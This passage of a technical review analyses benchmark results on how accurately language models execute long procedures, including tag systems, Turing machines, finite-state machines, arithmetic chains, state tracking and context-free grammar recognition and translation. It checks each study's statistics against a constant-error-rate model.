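The last column of the table provides another check. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a constant error rate per minute of human working time, which would make the task length for 50% success about 3 times the length for 80%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it is 4 to 6 times the length, which looks more like a mix of error rates. These are software tasks, measured in human time instead of steps.

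Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve suggesting agents become less error-prone as a task goes on cannot show that they do. The same curve can come from tasks with falling, constant or rising error rates, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases, because differences in difficulty make the runs agree with each other more often than they would if errors were independent.

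Even repeated runs rely on the assumption that the first 50 steps of a 100-step task are as hard as a 50-step task. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for either a given number of steps or twice as many and scoring only the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer version every time. The longer version also had longer lists in its prompt, and these caused the largest part of the drop. With the lists held fixed, asking for more steps made little difference to one model's accuracy but lowered the other's. For that second model, the longer lists explained only about half of the loss.

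## Models executing automata and rewriting systems step by step

Running a machine from given rules requires no planning, and a program can check every transition the model writes. In nearly all experiments of this kind from 2025 and 2026, longer runs failed more often. Accuracy fell at very different rates, even for a single model. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about one error in 485 steps on tag systems and about one in 44 on Turing machines. Much of that gap comes from differences in what each experiment counts as a step.

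### Tag systems over 30 steps and over 1,000

*Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces TMBench, a benchmark built from tag systems. A tag system has a queue of symbols, one rule for each symbol, and a deletion number m. At each step it reads the first symbol in the queue, adds the string in that symbol's rule to the back, and deletes m symbols from the front. It halts when fewer than m symbols remain. With m = 2 or more, tag systems can compute anything that a Turing machine can.

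One of the TMBench examples has m = 2, the starting queue BAEEC and the rules A → EDABC, B → D, C → EEEDD, D → BC and E → D. Its first three steps are:

| Step | Symbol read | Symbols added | Symbols deleted | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | D | BA | EECD |
| 2 | E | D | EE | CDD |
| 3 | C | EEEDD | CD | DEEEDD |

This run halts after 18 steps with a single D in the queue. In another run, the queue grows from 4 symbols to 20 over 30 steps. The model has to write out the whole queue at each step, so by the end it is copying about five times as many symbols per step as at the start.

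Errors also differ in whether they affect later steps, but TMBench counts both kinds as failures. When m = 2, the machine deletes every second symbol without reading it, as it does with the A in step 1, so miscopying that A would not change the rest of the run. Leaving out a symbol would shift the pairs, and the machine would read different symbols from then on.

Wu and colleagues generated 100 random systems with five symbols and m = 2, and had 35 models write out the queue after each step, for up to 30 steps. Eleven of the systems halted before step 30. The pass rate is the share of systems that a model ran to the end without an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 94%, Grok 3 86%, DeepSeek-V3 82%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 69% and GPT-4.1 26%. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters struggled even with the first step.

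Wu and colleagues also report the share of correct queues at each step, averaged over the 30 steps, which allows a check on the p^n model. If errors come at a constant rate and the language model never repairs them, this average should equal (p + p^2 + … + p^30)/30, where p = (pass rate)^(1/30).

| Model (2025) | Pass rate | Implied per-step accuracy | Average share of correct queues under p^n | Measured average |
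|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 99.8% | 97% | 96.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69% | 98.8% | 83% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 95.6% | 54% | 58.7% |
| o3-mini | 7% | 91.5% | 33% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7% | 91.5% | 33% | 10.5% |

The prediction is within five points of the measurement for the first four models, but it fails for Qwen3-32B, whose average is barely above its pass rate. Nearly all of Qwen3-32B's failed runs must have been wrong almost from the start, which small errors adding up over 30 steps would not produce. The same pattern would appear if answers were in the wrong format or cut off by the benchmark's limit of 16,384 output tokens.

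Wu and colleagues then selected ten systems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro continue each one for up to 1,000 steps. Every run failed, the earliest at step 16 and the latest at step 683. A 94% pass rate over 30 steps implies a per-step accuracy of 0.94^(1/30), or 99.79%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten runs fails by step 16 is 28%, so a failure that early is not surprising. However, about 24% of runs should last beyond step 683, and the chance that none of the ten would is 6%.

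This is weak evidence against a constant error rate, because 94 passes out of 100 are consistent with a true pass rate between about 87% and 97%, or an error rate between 1 in 225 steps and about 1 in 1,060. At 1 error in 225 steps, all ten runs would more likely than not fail by step 683. An error rate that rises as the queue gets longer would also fit the results.

Wu and colleagues conclude that Gemini inevitably fails as the number of steps grows because it generates text one token at a time. This follows if per-step accuracy stays below 1 and nothing corrects the errors, but GPT-4.1-mini completed more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi with voting on each move.

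They also argue that TMBench predicts performance on other reasoning tasks. For 12 of the models, the pass rate had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the average score on two mathematics tests and a science test. The 12 exclude DeepSeek-V3, which did much better on TMBench than its other scores would suggest, and o3-mini, which did much worse. Across all 35 models, the correlation was about 0.52. o3-mini scored 87% on a mathematics competition and 7% on TMBench, so solving hard problems clearly takes a different ability from carrying out many easy steps.

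### What a 25% accuracy at step 60 means

Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, tested actual Turing machines. They wrote the machine's state into the tape, directly to the left of the symbol under the head, so that every transition became a replacement of a few characters. One of their machines inverts a string of zeros and ones, which they write as S0 and S1. In state Q0, on reading S1, it writes S0, stays in Q0 and moves right. The model carries this out by replacing Q0S1 with S0Q0:

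Q0 S1 S1 S0 S0 … becomes S0 Q0 S1 S0 S0 …

The model performed one transition per turn and then waited for the command to continue. The prompt divided each transition into seven steps, such as finding the state, finding the matching rule and making the replacement, and the model had to explain each one. A program checked the tape after every turn and ended the run at the first error.

Lima and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 116 random machines. The machines had 2, 4 or 8 states, started with a tape of 8, 16, 32 or 64 symbols, and halted after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 transitions. The test set included two machines for each combination, except that the researchers found none with two states and an eight-symbol tape that ran for 64 or 128 transitions. Each model ran every machine twice, once with the full message history and once with only the instructions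 and the current tape.

Accuracy fell as the number of transitions grew, and it fell less steeply as the tape got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro with full history did best. Only it and GPT-5.2, also with full history, completed any run of 128 transitions. Gemini's accuracy dropped below 25% from about step 60, which Lima and colleagues interpret as a 25% chance of predicting a correct transition. Their own formula defines something else:

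accuracy at step i = (runs with at least i correct transitions) / (runs on machines that need at least i transitions)

Since a run ends at its first error, this is the survival rate. A quarter of the runs made 60 correct transitions in a row, which under p^n implies a per-step accuracy of

0.25^(1/60) = 0.977

or one error in about 44 transitions. A real 25% chance per transition would be incompatible with the rest of the results. A run that had reached step 60 would then have a chance of about 10^−41 of reaching step 128, and some of Gemini's runs did.

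The 97.7% estimate is uncertain. Only 44 of the 116 machines need 60 or more transitions, so 25% is about 11 correct runs. Sampling error alone allows a per-step accuracy between about 96.8% and 98.5%.

Lima and colleagues describe a sharp drop in accuracy after about 20 transitions in all four models. With a constant error rate per step, there would be no such threshold, and Gemini would already have failed 37% of its runs by step 20. Part of the drop may arise because machines that halt after 8 or 16 transitions leave the calculation at that point, and the remaining ones may be harder at every step as well as longer.

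Gemini's error rate here is about eleven times its rate on TMBench. Lima and colleagues caution that the two benchmarks use different machines and prompts, so their results are not directly comparable. One difference is the size of a step. If each of the seven parts of a transition counted as a step, the error rate would be about 1 in 300, much closer to the 1 in 485 on tag systems. Each transition also required the model to rewrite a tape of up to 64 symbols, while the TMBench queues started with at most nine.

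Accuracy was higher with the full history than without it. In the running-sum task, by contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that deleting the earlier turns helped models that answered without reasoning. But a running-sum conversation continues after a mistake, so its history can contain errors for the model to copy. Lima and colleagues ended each run at the first error, so their histories contained only correct transitions, which they suggest acted much like worked examples. The 116 Gemini runs cost $199 with the history and $71 without.

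Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, beat two models from spring 2026. All four models ran with their providers' default reasoning settings, so this ranking is weak evidence of the best that each can do.

### Equal step counts, unequal difficulty

An experiment must hold the number of steps fixed and change something else to test whether that number is what makes a run hard. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) did this with finite-state machines. The states were named with nouns and the actions with adjectives, all unrelated everyday words, so a model could not guess the next state from meaning. The prompt listed every transition in the form "From cat, on action red, go to desk." In each turn the model received an action and had to name the new state.

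Samiei and colleagues compared two finite-state machines with 80 transitions each, one with 2 states and 40 actions and the other with 40 states and 2 actions. Over 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 100% accuracy on the 40-state machine but fell to about 50% on the 2-state machine. Qwen3-235B also did much better on the 40-state machine. A run counts as correct only if every step so far was correct, so the 50% is the share of runs with no errors, not the result of guessing between two states. It implies a per-step accuracy of about 98.6%.

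Both machines had the same number of steps and the same number of rules, so neither can explain the gap. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble finding one rule among the 40 similar ones that apply to its current state. This explanation works only if the model looks up the state before the action. With 2 states and 40 actions, knowing the state narrows the list to 40 rules, but knowing the action narrows it to two. With 40 states and 2 actions, it is the reverse. Looking up the state first is plausible because the state comes first in every line.

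Wu and colleagues found a similar effect on tag systems when they raised the deletion number m and kept the 30-step limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance was stable for m from 2 to 9, declined steadily from 10, and approached zero above 15. Raising m doesn't make the rule harder to state, but the model has to count off more symbols at every step.

Difficulty can also vary within a single run. *LEAD* (2026) tested models on long puzzles whose prompts included the solution strategy, so the models only had to execute it. It reports that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps.

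Samiei and colleagues also gave models two actions per turn instead of one on a machine with 4 states and 5 actions, so the models had to take two steps before answering. Without reasoning, performance collapsed, because the models needed the state after the first action to look up the second and had nowhere to write it down. When they could reason before answering, they wrote out the intermediate state and did much better. In the running-sum task, models without a chain of thought could likewise add up only a few words in a single turn.

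Samiei and colleagues recommend splitting work into turns of one step each, which is sensible for models that answer directly. They also claim in their introduction that reasoning does not prevent the collapse in accuracy at higher complexities, but the two-action experiment shows only that reasoning helps considerably at a low complexity.

Even with one action per turn, the 4-state machine was hard for the Qwen models. The best, Qwen3-235B, reached only about 50% on the full task. In the smaller models, per-turn accuracy declined as the conversation went on, even though Samiei and colleagues scored each turn relative to the model's own previous state. They attribute the decline to the model's earlier errors. However, Sinha and colleagues supplied error-free histories and showed that longer conversations can lower accuracy even without earlier errors. The finite-state experiment did not separate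 the two causes.

### Runs that end without an answer

A run can fail without containing a wrong transition. Some models stop early, repeat themselves or never give an answer, and these failures can become more common as runs get longer. They account for a substantial part of the fall in average accuracy from 63% to 20% that Panda and colleagues measured as their procedures grew from 5 steps to 95.

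Each of the 55,000 problems gives two numbers, S1 and S2, and a list of instructions such as S3 = S1 + S2, S4 = S3 − S2 and S5 = S4 / S2. The model has to carry them out in order, show the intermediate values and put the final one between two answer tags. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps. Missing answers made up 29% of failures at 5 steps and 43% at 95.

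By these figures, about 89% of outputs at 5 steps contained an answer, and about 71% of those answers were correct. At 95 steps, about 65% contained an answer, and about 31% of those were correct. Accuracy on answered problems thus fell by 40 points, nearly as much as the 43-point fall across all problems. The models may have failed to answer the problems they found hardest, in which case 31% overstates their accuracy on 95-step problems as a whole.

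The missing answers are partly due to the prompt, which required both all intermediate steps and an output containing only the tagged answer. A tight output limit is a less likely cause, because Panda and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. If a model used them all without answering, they ran the problem again with the longest context the model supports.

Accuracy fell from 60% at 5 to 15 steps to 34% at 85 to 95 steps even on problems where every value stayed below 100, so larger numbers don't explain the decline either. They do make the problems harder, since accuracy was lower on problems with larger intermediate values, and repeated multiplication can produce values with more than a hundred digits.

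As derivations got longer, the share of first errors due to losing track of the procedure rose from 22.5% to 36.3%. These errors include using the wrong earlier value, swapping two operands and skipping a step. Arithmetic slips were still the most common first error at every length. Keeping track was also harder when steps could refer to older results. At a fixed length, models completed 46% of the steps before their first error when each step used only the most recent results, but 38% when it could use any of the last seven. Most of this drop had occurred once steps could use any of the last four.

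Accuracy varied widely between models and between problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 56.6% of the whole benchmark, but 96.8% of 2,000 easier problems, which had inputs between 0 and 1 and no references to older results. These problems covered the full range of 5 to 95 steps, so 95 steps alone are not too many for a large open model of 2025. The study tested no commercial frontier models.

### What the MD5 experiment changed

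In the MD5 experiment, gpt-oss-120b got the right hash in most of its completed runs of 196 tool calls. Pai and Xian are more optimistic and argue from this result that a model can direct a long, exact procedure by itself if it has the right context. Their setup differs from the automaton experiments in several ways that make each step easier.

Tools did the arithmetic in the MD5 task, which is its most important difference from running a tag system. MD5 keeps a state of four 32-bit numbers and updates it in 64 rounds. In each round, the model called one tool to fetch constants, another to combine three of the four numbers, and a third to compute the new value. The model had to choose the next call, copy the numbers into it correctly and rotate the four values into their new positions. The MD5 state also stays the same size, whereas a tag system's queue can keep growing.

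The model also needed its own earlier reasoning to stay in its context. Many services delete this reasoning before the model's next turn. When Pai and Xian removed it, success collapsed, even though the model, prompt and input were the same. Moving the identical text from the reasoning channel to the ordinary reply did not help, and the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Since missing information cannot explain this, a likelier reason is that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to treat its reasoning channel as working memory and its replies as finished output.

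The same weights can give very different results depending on the software that runs them. On a second provider's servers, with the reasoning kept, gpt-oss-120b gave no hash in 71 of 73 runs and a wrong one in the other two. On the first provider's servers, nearly half of the runs without a hash stopped within the first 24 calls.

In a harder version, Pai and Xian replaced the tools with more copies of gpt-oss-120b. Each copy received a single operation in a fresh context, and the system took the majority answer of three attempts. The copies sometimes subtracted the wrong multiple of 2^32 when adding large numbers, but voting removed most of these errors. Almost all the runs that still failed did so because the main model mishandled the four values, and correcting every arithmetic error did not fix those runs.

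The experiment shows that a model with about 5.5 billion active parameters can sometimes carry an exact state through 196 calls. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because the runs without a hash include aborted development runs, and it is unclear how many of these the model would have finished. It also cannot show whether accuracy falls as derivations get longer, because every input required the same 64 rounds. Pai and Xian point out that longer inputs would add more blocks of 64 rounds without making the instructions more complicated.

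### Frontier models in late 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are at least a year old. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested four newer ones: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In its benchmark, StateBench, the model gets a list of 8 to 64,000 updates to a few variables and must give their final values. The benchmark uses four kinds of update, all of them regular in the Chomsky hierarchy.

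| Name in StateBench | What an update does | Example | Result for the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Sets a value that never changes | let x = 4 | Strong |
| Aperiodic | Overwrites a value with a new constant | x = 4, later x = 2 | Strong |
| Soluble | Changes a value by a fixed amount | x = x + 5 | Falls to chance |
| General finite | Swaps two variables | (x, y) = (y, x) | Falls to chance |

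Accuracy on the two harder versions fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The benchmark derives all four versions of a problem from the same original, with the same number of variables and with updates in the same places, so the number of updates cannot explain why two versions are easy and two are hard.

Lists of updates differ in how many of the updates affect the answer. When every update overwrites a value, the final value of x depends only on the last assignment to x, and a model can find that line without following the others. Even a list of 64,000 such updates therefore requires only a short derivation. When every update adds to x, all of them affect the result, and an error in any of them persists to the end. The paper calls this property sensitivity and measures it by counting the steps at which a changed value could alter the final output.

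Accuracy can collapse to chance at this length even if the error rate per step is low. In the plainest of the benchmark's six text formats, an update takes at least about five tokens, so 10,000 tokens hold at most around 2,000 updates. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on tag systems, only 14% of runs would be free of errors after 2,000 updates. In 2025, GPT-5 summed 2,176 numbers with 80% accuracy on a task that resembles the soluble kind but has only one variable. The newer results are not obviously worse than that, and StateBench scores only the final state, so it can't show where the errors occurred.

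The paper also reports results for small networks of 275 million parameters, trained on lists of 8 to 256 updates and tested on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the two easier kinds of update at the lengths they had seen but lost accuracy on longer lists, and they did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet networks, which are recurrent and update a fixed-size memory at every token, kept perfect accuracy up to 64,000 updates on every kind except swaps. On swaps, the better of two versions stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length.

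These networks answered without a chain of thought, so they used recurrent memory for the intermediate computation that a transformer would have to write out. Sinha and colleagues found a hint of the same advantage in a released model. Qwen3-Next, which combines Gated DeltaNet with ordinary attention, could add up more numbers in one turn than larger attention-only models, although the models also differ in their training.

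## Models recognising and generating strings from a grammar

To decide whether a grammar generates a string, a model receives the rules and the string and has to find a derivation of the string or establish that there is none. By contrast, when a model runs a tag system or a Turing machine, the rules fix each next step and the model only has to carry it out.

RELIC tests whether a model can tell if a string belongs to a given grammar. When Petty and colleagues ran it on eight models in spring 2025, the best one scored 70%, where guessing gives 50%, and all eight were near chance on the largest grammars. Generating a string can be easier or harder than recognising one, depending on how much freedom the model has in choosing it.

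### Searching for a derivation

Take a grammar with five rules: S → PQ, P → PQ, Q → QP, P → a and Q → b. The strings abaa and aaba both contain three a's and one b, but the grammar generates only abaa:

S ⇒ PQ ⇒ aQ ⇒ aQP ⇒ aQPP ⇒ abPP ⇒ abaP ⇒ abaa

Checking these seven rule applications is easy, but finding them takes more work. S always becomes P followed by Q, so the string has to split into a left part that P can generate and a right part that Q can generate. A four-symbol string can split in three places.

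| String | Split | Can P generate the left part? | Can Q generate the right part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| abaa | a + baa | Yes | Yes |
| abaa | ab + aa | Yes | No |
| abaa | aba + a | Yes | No |
| aaba | a + aba | Yes | No |
| aaba | aa + ba | No | Yes |
| aaba | aab + a | No | No |

Each "yes" or "no" for a part with several symbols requires a smaller search of the same kind. Jerad and colleagues point out that a general method has to consider every split, because the string doesn't show in advance which one is right. One good split is enough to accept abaa, but aaba can be rejected only if every split fails. Filling the CYK table takes 38 rule checks for either string.

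This grammar also has a shortcut. P generates an a followed by any number of Q-strings, and Q generates a b followed by any number of P-strings, so the grammar generates exactly the strings that begin with ab. A model that learned this rule could classify a string of any length from its first two symbols. Large random grammars are unlikely to have such a simple description, but a long string may still be easy to reject, for example if it contains a pair of adjacent symbols that no derivation can produce.

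Search mistakes affect strings in the language differently from strings outside it. A model that misses the only valid split will reject a string that belongs to the language. To accept a string that doesn't belong, it has to misread a rule or use one that isn't in the grammar. A model that stops searching early still has to answer yes or no, and it may favour one answer.

### How RELIC is built

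RELIC's grammars are in Chomsky normal form, so they have two kinds of rule. A nonlexical rule, like S → PQ, produces two nonterminals, and a lexical rule, like P → a, produces one terminal. Petty and colleagues generated about 1,000 random grammars with fewer than 500 rules of each kind. They kept the 200 across which the numbers of terminals, nonterminals, lexical rules and nonlexical rules were least correlated.

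For each grammar, the RELIC tests were meant to include ten strings that belong to the language (members) and ten that do not (non-members) at every length from 1 to 50, or 1,000 strings in total. Members were produced by applying the grammar's rules at random. Non-members are random sequences of terminals, excluding any that the grammar generates. The RELIC software can also make harder, more plausible non-members through small edits to members, but the published tests did not use them.

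Many of the grammars generate fewer than ten member strings at some lengths. None of them generates a string of one symbol, because the start symbol always produces two nonterminals. The set therefore contains more non-members than members, in a proportion that varies with length and grammar.

The prompt contains the whole grammar and one string, and the model may use any strategy as long as its response ends with "Yes" or "No". Because of the cost, o3 and the three open-weight models were tested on at most two strings of each kind per length. The tests on OpenAI's models alone cost about $15,000.

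### Accuracy on grammars of different sizes

Petty and colleagues report two scores. Class-balanced accuracy gives members and non-members equal weight, so a model that always answers "no" scores 50%. Macro F1 is harsher on such a model. For each of the two answers, it combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) and recall (how many of the strings that deserve that answer receive it):

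F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". With equal numbers of members and non-members, a coin flip scores 50%, but a model that always answers "no" scores 67% for "no" and 0% for "yes", which averages to 33%.

| Model | Class-balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 63.4% | 57.5% |
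| o4-mini | 59.2% | 58.1% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 54.1% | 44.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 53.9% | 48.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9% | 29.6% |

The most accurate model that Dong and colleagues tested on ChomskyBench was o3, at 70.4%. If it guessed whenever it could not work out the answer, it solved about 41% of the questions. The two Gemma models and the small DeepSeek model were at chance, and their F1 scores are about what a model that nearly always gives the same answer would get.

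Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of nonlexical rules. Several models did well on small grammars, but near 500 nonlexical rules all eight models were at or below chance. Accuracy also fell as strings got longer, most sharply at a length between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

A string of 15 symbols has a derivation of 29 rule applications, about as many steps as the tag-system runs that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed without an error 94% of the time. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but the length of the derivation alone gives no reason to expect failure at 15 symbols. Searching for the derivation takes many more steps. With 500 nonlexical rules, filling the CYK table for 15 symbols requires 280,000 rule checks.

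The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what goes wrong. On a small grammar, gpt-4.1-mini listed all four ways to split a five-symbol string and found the right one. It then derived the first four symbols by applying the same rule three times, ignoring the irrelevant rules. The small DeepSeek model made basic errors. Given a one-symbol string, it found a rule that produces that symbol and answered "yes", although no RELIC grammar generates a string that short. It rejected another string because the symbol t27 was missing, but t27 did not occur anywhere in the grammar. The string was indeed a non-member, so the answer was scored as correct despite the wrong argument. Petty and colleagues also found that models shift from parsing to guessing as strings get longer.

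They fine-tuned the two Gemma models on 100 of the grammars to test whether small models merely misunderstood the question. Accuracy did not change significantly. But the training examples paired each question with a bare "yes" or "no", which teaches a model to answer without a chain of thought. A transformer that answers this way probably cannot recognise context-free languages in general. Training on full derivations might have given a different result.

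Grammars of similar size differed a lot in difficulty, especially for the better models, and the same grammars were hard for most models. Some property of the grammars must therefore matter besides size and length. Ambiguity is one candidate, since it affects how much work parsing takes.

### Correlations with grammar size

Across the 200 grammars, Petty and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between each model's score and the logarithm of the number of nonlexical rules. The correlation depends heavily on which score is used.

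| Model | Correlation with macro F1 | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | −0.79 | −0.36 |
| o3 | −0.75 | −0.40 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.61 | −0.19 |
| gpt-4.1 | −0.59 | −0.27 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | −0.57 | −0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.38 | −0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | −0.10 | −0.05 |

For o3, a straight-line fit to grammar size accounts for 56% of the variation in F1 between grammars but only 16% of the variation in accuracy (these shares are the squared correlations).

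gpt-4.1-nano averaged 54% accuracy, so it was near chance on most grammars and its accuracy had little room to fall as they grew. Its near-zero correlations therefore do not mean that large grammars are as easy for it as small ones. The floor at chance also weakens the correlations of better models. Once o3's accuracy reaches chance, adding rules cannot lower it further, and the curve flattens where a straight line would keep falling.

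The mix of member and non-member strings probably explains much of the gap between the two columns. Suppose a model answers "no" to every string. On a grammar with 500 members and 500 non-members, its raw accuracy is 50% and its macro F1 is 33%. On a grammar that could supply only 100 members, the same answers give a raw accuracy of 83% and a macro F1 of 45%. Raw accuracy would therefore differ by 33 points between the two grammars, and F1 by only 12, even though the model is no more skilled on one than the other. If the correlations use raw accuracy, this extra variation would hide part of the effect of grammar size.

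Macro F1 has a different weakness, because it also falls when a model's answers become more one-sided. Gemma 3 4B's class-balanced accuracy was at chance, so it had almost no parsing ability to lose, yet its F1 correlates at −0.61 with grammar size. The most likely reason is that it gave the same answer more often on larger grammars. This effect may also explain part of the strong F1 correlations for o3 and o4-mini.

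The other rule counts suggest that prompt length is not the main problem. Every rule adds a line to the prompt, so if length were the main problem, lexical rules should lower accuracy about as much as nonlexical ones. For o3, the correlation between F1 and the logarithm of the number of lexical rules is only −0.22. Having more ways to combine nonterminals lowers accuracy because it makes the search larger.

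### Why longer strings seem to help

Petty and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from the model, the number of nonlexical rules and the string length. They took base-10 logarithms of the number of rules and the length and centred them on their averages. Each slope below is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one of these grows tenfold and the other stays at its average. The fourth column is each model's predicted accuracy when both are at their averages, calculated by adding the regression's constants.

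| Model | Tenfold more rules | Tenfold longer string | Predicted accuracy at the average | Class-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | −2.3 | −26.8 | 46.6% | 54.1% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | −24.2 | +0.7 | 59.7% | 63.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | −10.3 | +15.9 | 66.0% | 53.9% |
| o4-mini | −14.4 | +8.7 | 68.3% | 59.2% |
| o3 | −23.5 | −1.4 | 72.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.4 | +28.4 | 54.4% | 48.8% |
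| Gemma 3 4B | −9.9 | +41.2 | 53.9% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −9.8 | +28.0 | 56.2% | 47.9% |

More rules lower accuracy for every model, as expected. But longer strings appear to raise accuracy for five of the eight models, and the effect of length is not statistically significant for gpt-4.1-mini and o3. This seems to contradict the finding that accuracy falls with length.

A model's answering habits can produce such slopes without any change in skill. If members make up a share w of the strings at some length, and the model is right on a share a of the members and a share b of the non-members, then

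raw accuracy = w · a + (1 − w) · b

Suppose that the grammar generates 45% of the test strings at length 10 and 25% at length 50. A model that always answers "no" would go from 55% to 75% accuracy, and one that always answers "yes" would go from 45% to 25%. Neither has learned anything about the strings, and each has a class-balanced accuracy of 50% at both lengths. Accuracy also changes if a model becomes more likely to give one of the answers as strings get longer, whenever one kind of string outnumbers the other.

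At length 50, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-4.1-mini answered "yes" to nearly every string, while gpt-4.1 answered "no" to most strings at every length. gpt-4.1-nano has the steepest negative slope and gpt-4.1 a clearly positive one, as the formula predicts if most strings are non-members. The Gemma models give the clearest sign that something other than skill affects the slopes, because both were at chance in class-balanced accuracy and so had no ability that could improve with length.

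Whether this explanation holds depends on whether the regression used balanced classes, and the paper is contradictory about this. Petty and colleagues write in the main text that their analyses of accuracy against size and length rebalance the classes, and they kept this statement in the version published in July 2026. But they explain in the appendix that they chose not to rebalance at each length, because the lengths of the strings a grammar can generate are a property of that grammar.

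The last two columns of the table support the appendix, at least for the regression. If the classes were balanced, regression accuracy and class-balanced accuracy should roughly agree. Instead, the two models that lean towards "yes" score 4 and 8 points lower in the regression than in class-balanced accuracy, and the other six score 2 to 12 points higher, as expected if non-members outnumber members. The 12-point gap for gpt-4.1 would require members to be at most about 37% of the strings. This estimate is rough because a prediction for the average grammar and length is not quite the same as an average over all strings.

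Petty and colleagues most likely balanced the classes in the headline scores and the accuracy curves but not in the regression. If so, the regression's length slopes are weak evidence of how string length affects recognition. The accuracy curves that average over members and non-members are better evidence, and they fall as strings get longer.

### Translating with a paired grammar

A model can get a yes/no answer right by luck, but almost never a string of invented words. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) asked models to translate between two invented languages. A synchronous grammar defines both languages with rules that each have two right-hand sides, one per language. The prompt contains the grammar and a sentence in one language, and the model must write the matching sentence in the other.

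One prompt asks for a translation of "sirlob rofxew livhuj", a subject, a verb and an object. The lexical rules pair these words with "zatpuj", "tuvrol" and "vacfaq". One nonlexical rule puts the verb before the object in the source language and after it in the target language, and another moves the subject from the front to the end. The correct translation is therefore "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj". The full derivation takes 15 rule applications, but looking up the three words and reversing their order gives the same result.

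Translation combines recognition and generation. The model has to work out the structure of the source sentence, but a derivation is guaranteed to exist, so it never has to prove that there is none. Petty, Goe and Linzen tested three GPT-5 models and three Gemma 3 models on sentences of 3 to 50 words. They counted a translation as correct only if it matched the expected sentence exactly.

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
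|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7% | 97.5% | 4.6% |
| 117 | 97.9% | 94.6% | 2.9% |
| 837 | 91.2% | 57.5% | 0.8% |
| 4,037 | 75.0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 6,037 | 68.8% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 8,037 | 48.7% | 1.3% | 0% |

The Gemma models, which had up to 12 billion parameters, did not produce a single correct translation in this experiment.

Larger grammars did not make the derivations longer. The 57-rule grammar printed in the paper has 26 nonlexical rules and 31 lexical ones, and the other grammars exceed 57 rules by round numbers such as 20, 60 and 780, so Petty, Goe and Linzen seem to have kept the nonlexical rules and added vocabulary. A ten-word sentence then needs about the same derivation with 8,037 rules as with 57, but the model has to find each word in a vocabulary hundreds of times larger. They conclude that the difficulty lies in applying a larger set of rules over longer derivations, but the size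 experiment supports only the part about the larger set of rules.

GPT-5's most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, copying a source word without translating it, and leaving words out. Word order was a much smaller problem. With 8,037 grammar rules, ignoring word order when grading would raise GPT-5's score only from 48.7% to 55.8%.

Weaker models had more trouble with structure. With 57 rules, GPT-5-nano chose exactly the right words in 80.4% of its translations, but only 4.6% of all translations also had them in the right order. In a separate experiment with a 46-rule grammar, it translated 89.2% of sentences correctly when both languages used the same word order and 12.1% when the target language put the verb last. The finding that word order barely matters for GPT-5 therefore does not hold for every model.

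Sentence length does change the length of the derivation, and accuracy fell as sentences grew.

| Average sentence length in the group | GPT-5 | GPT-5 predicted from the shortest group | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 words | 95.0% | 95.0% | 61.5% |
| 10.5 words | 85.9% | 90.7% | 49.5% |
| 15.5 words | 80.1% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| 20.5 words | 75.3% | 82.6% | 45.9% |
| 36.5 words | 73.4% | 71.1% | 46.7% |

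The prediction assumes a constant error rate per word. GPT-5's measured accuracy falls faster than predicted at first and then levels off, which is the pattern produced by pooling easy and hard problems. Each length group mixes sentences from all the grammar sizes. GPT-5-mini was nearly perfect on the small grammars and nearly always wrong on the large ones, so its accuracy stays close to 50% at most lengths. Within a single grammar size, the effect of length could be steeper or shallower than in these averages.

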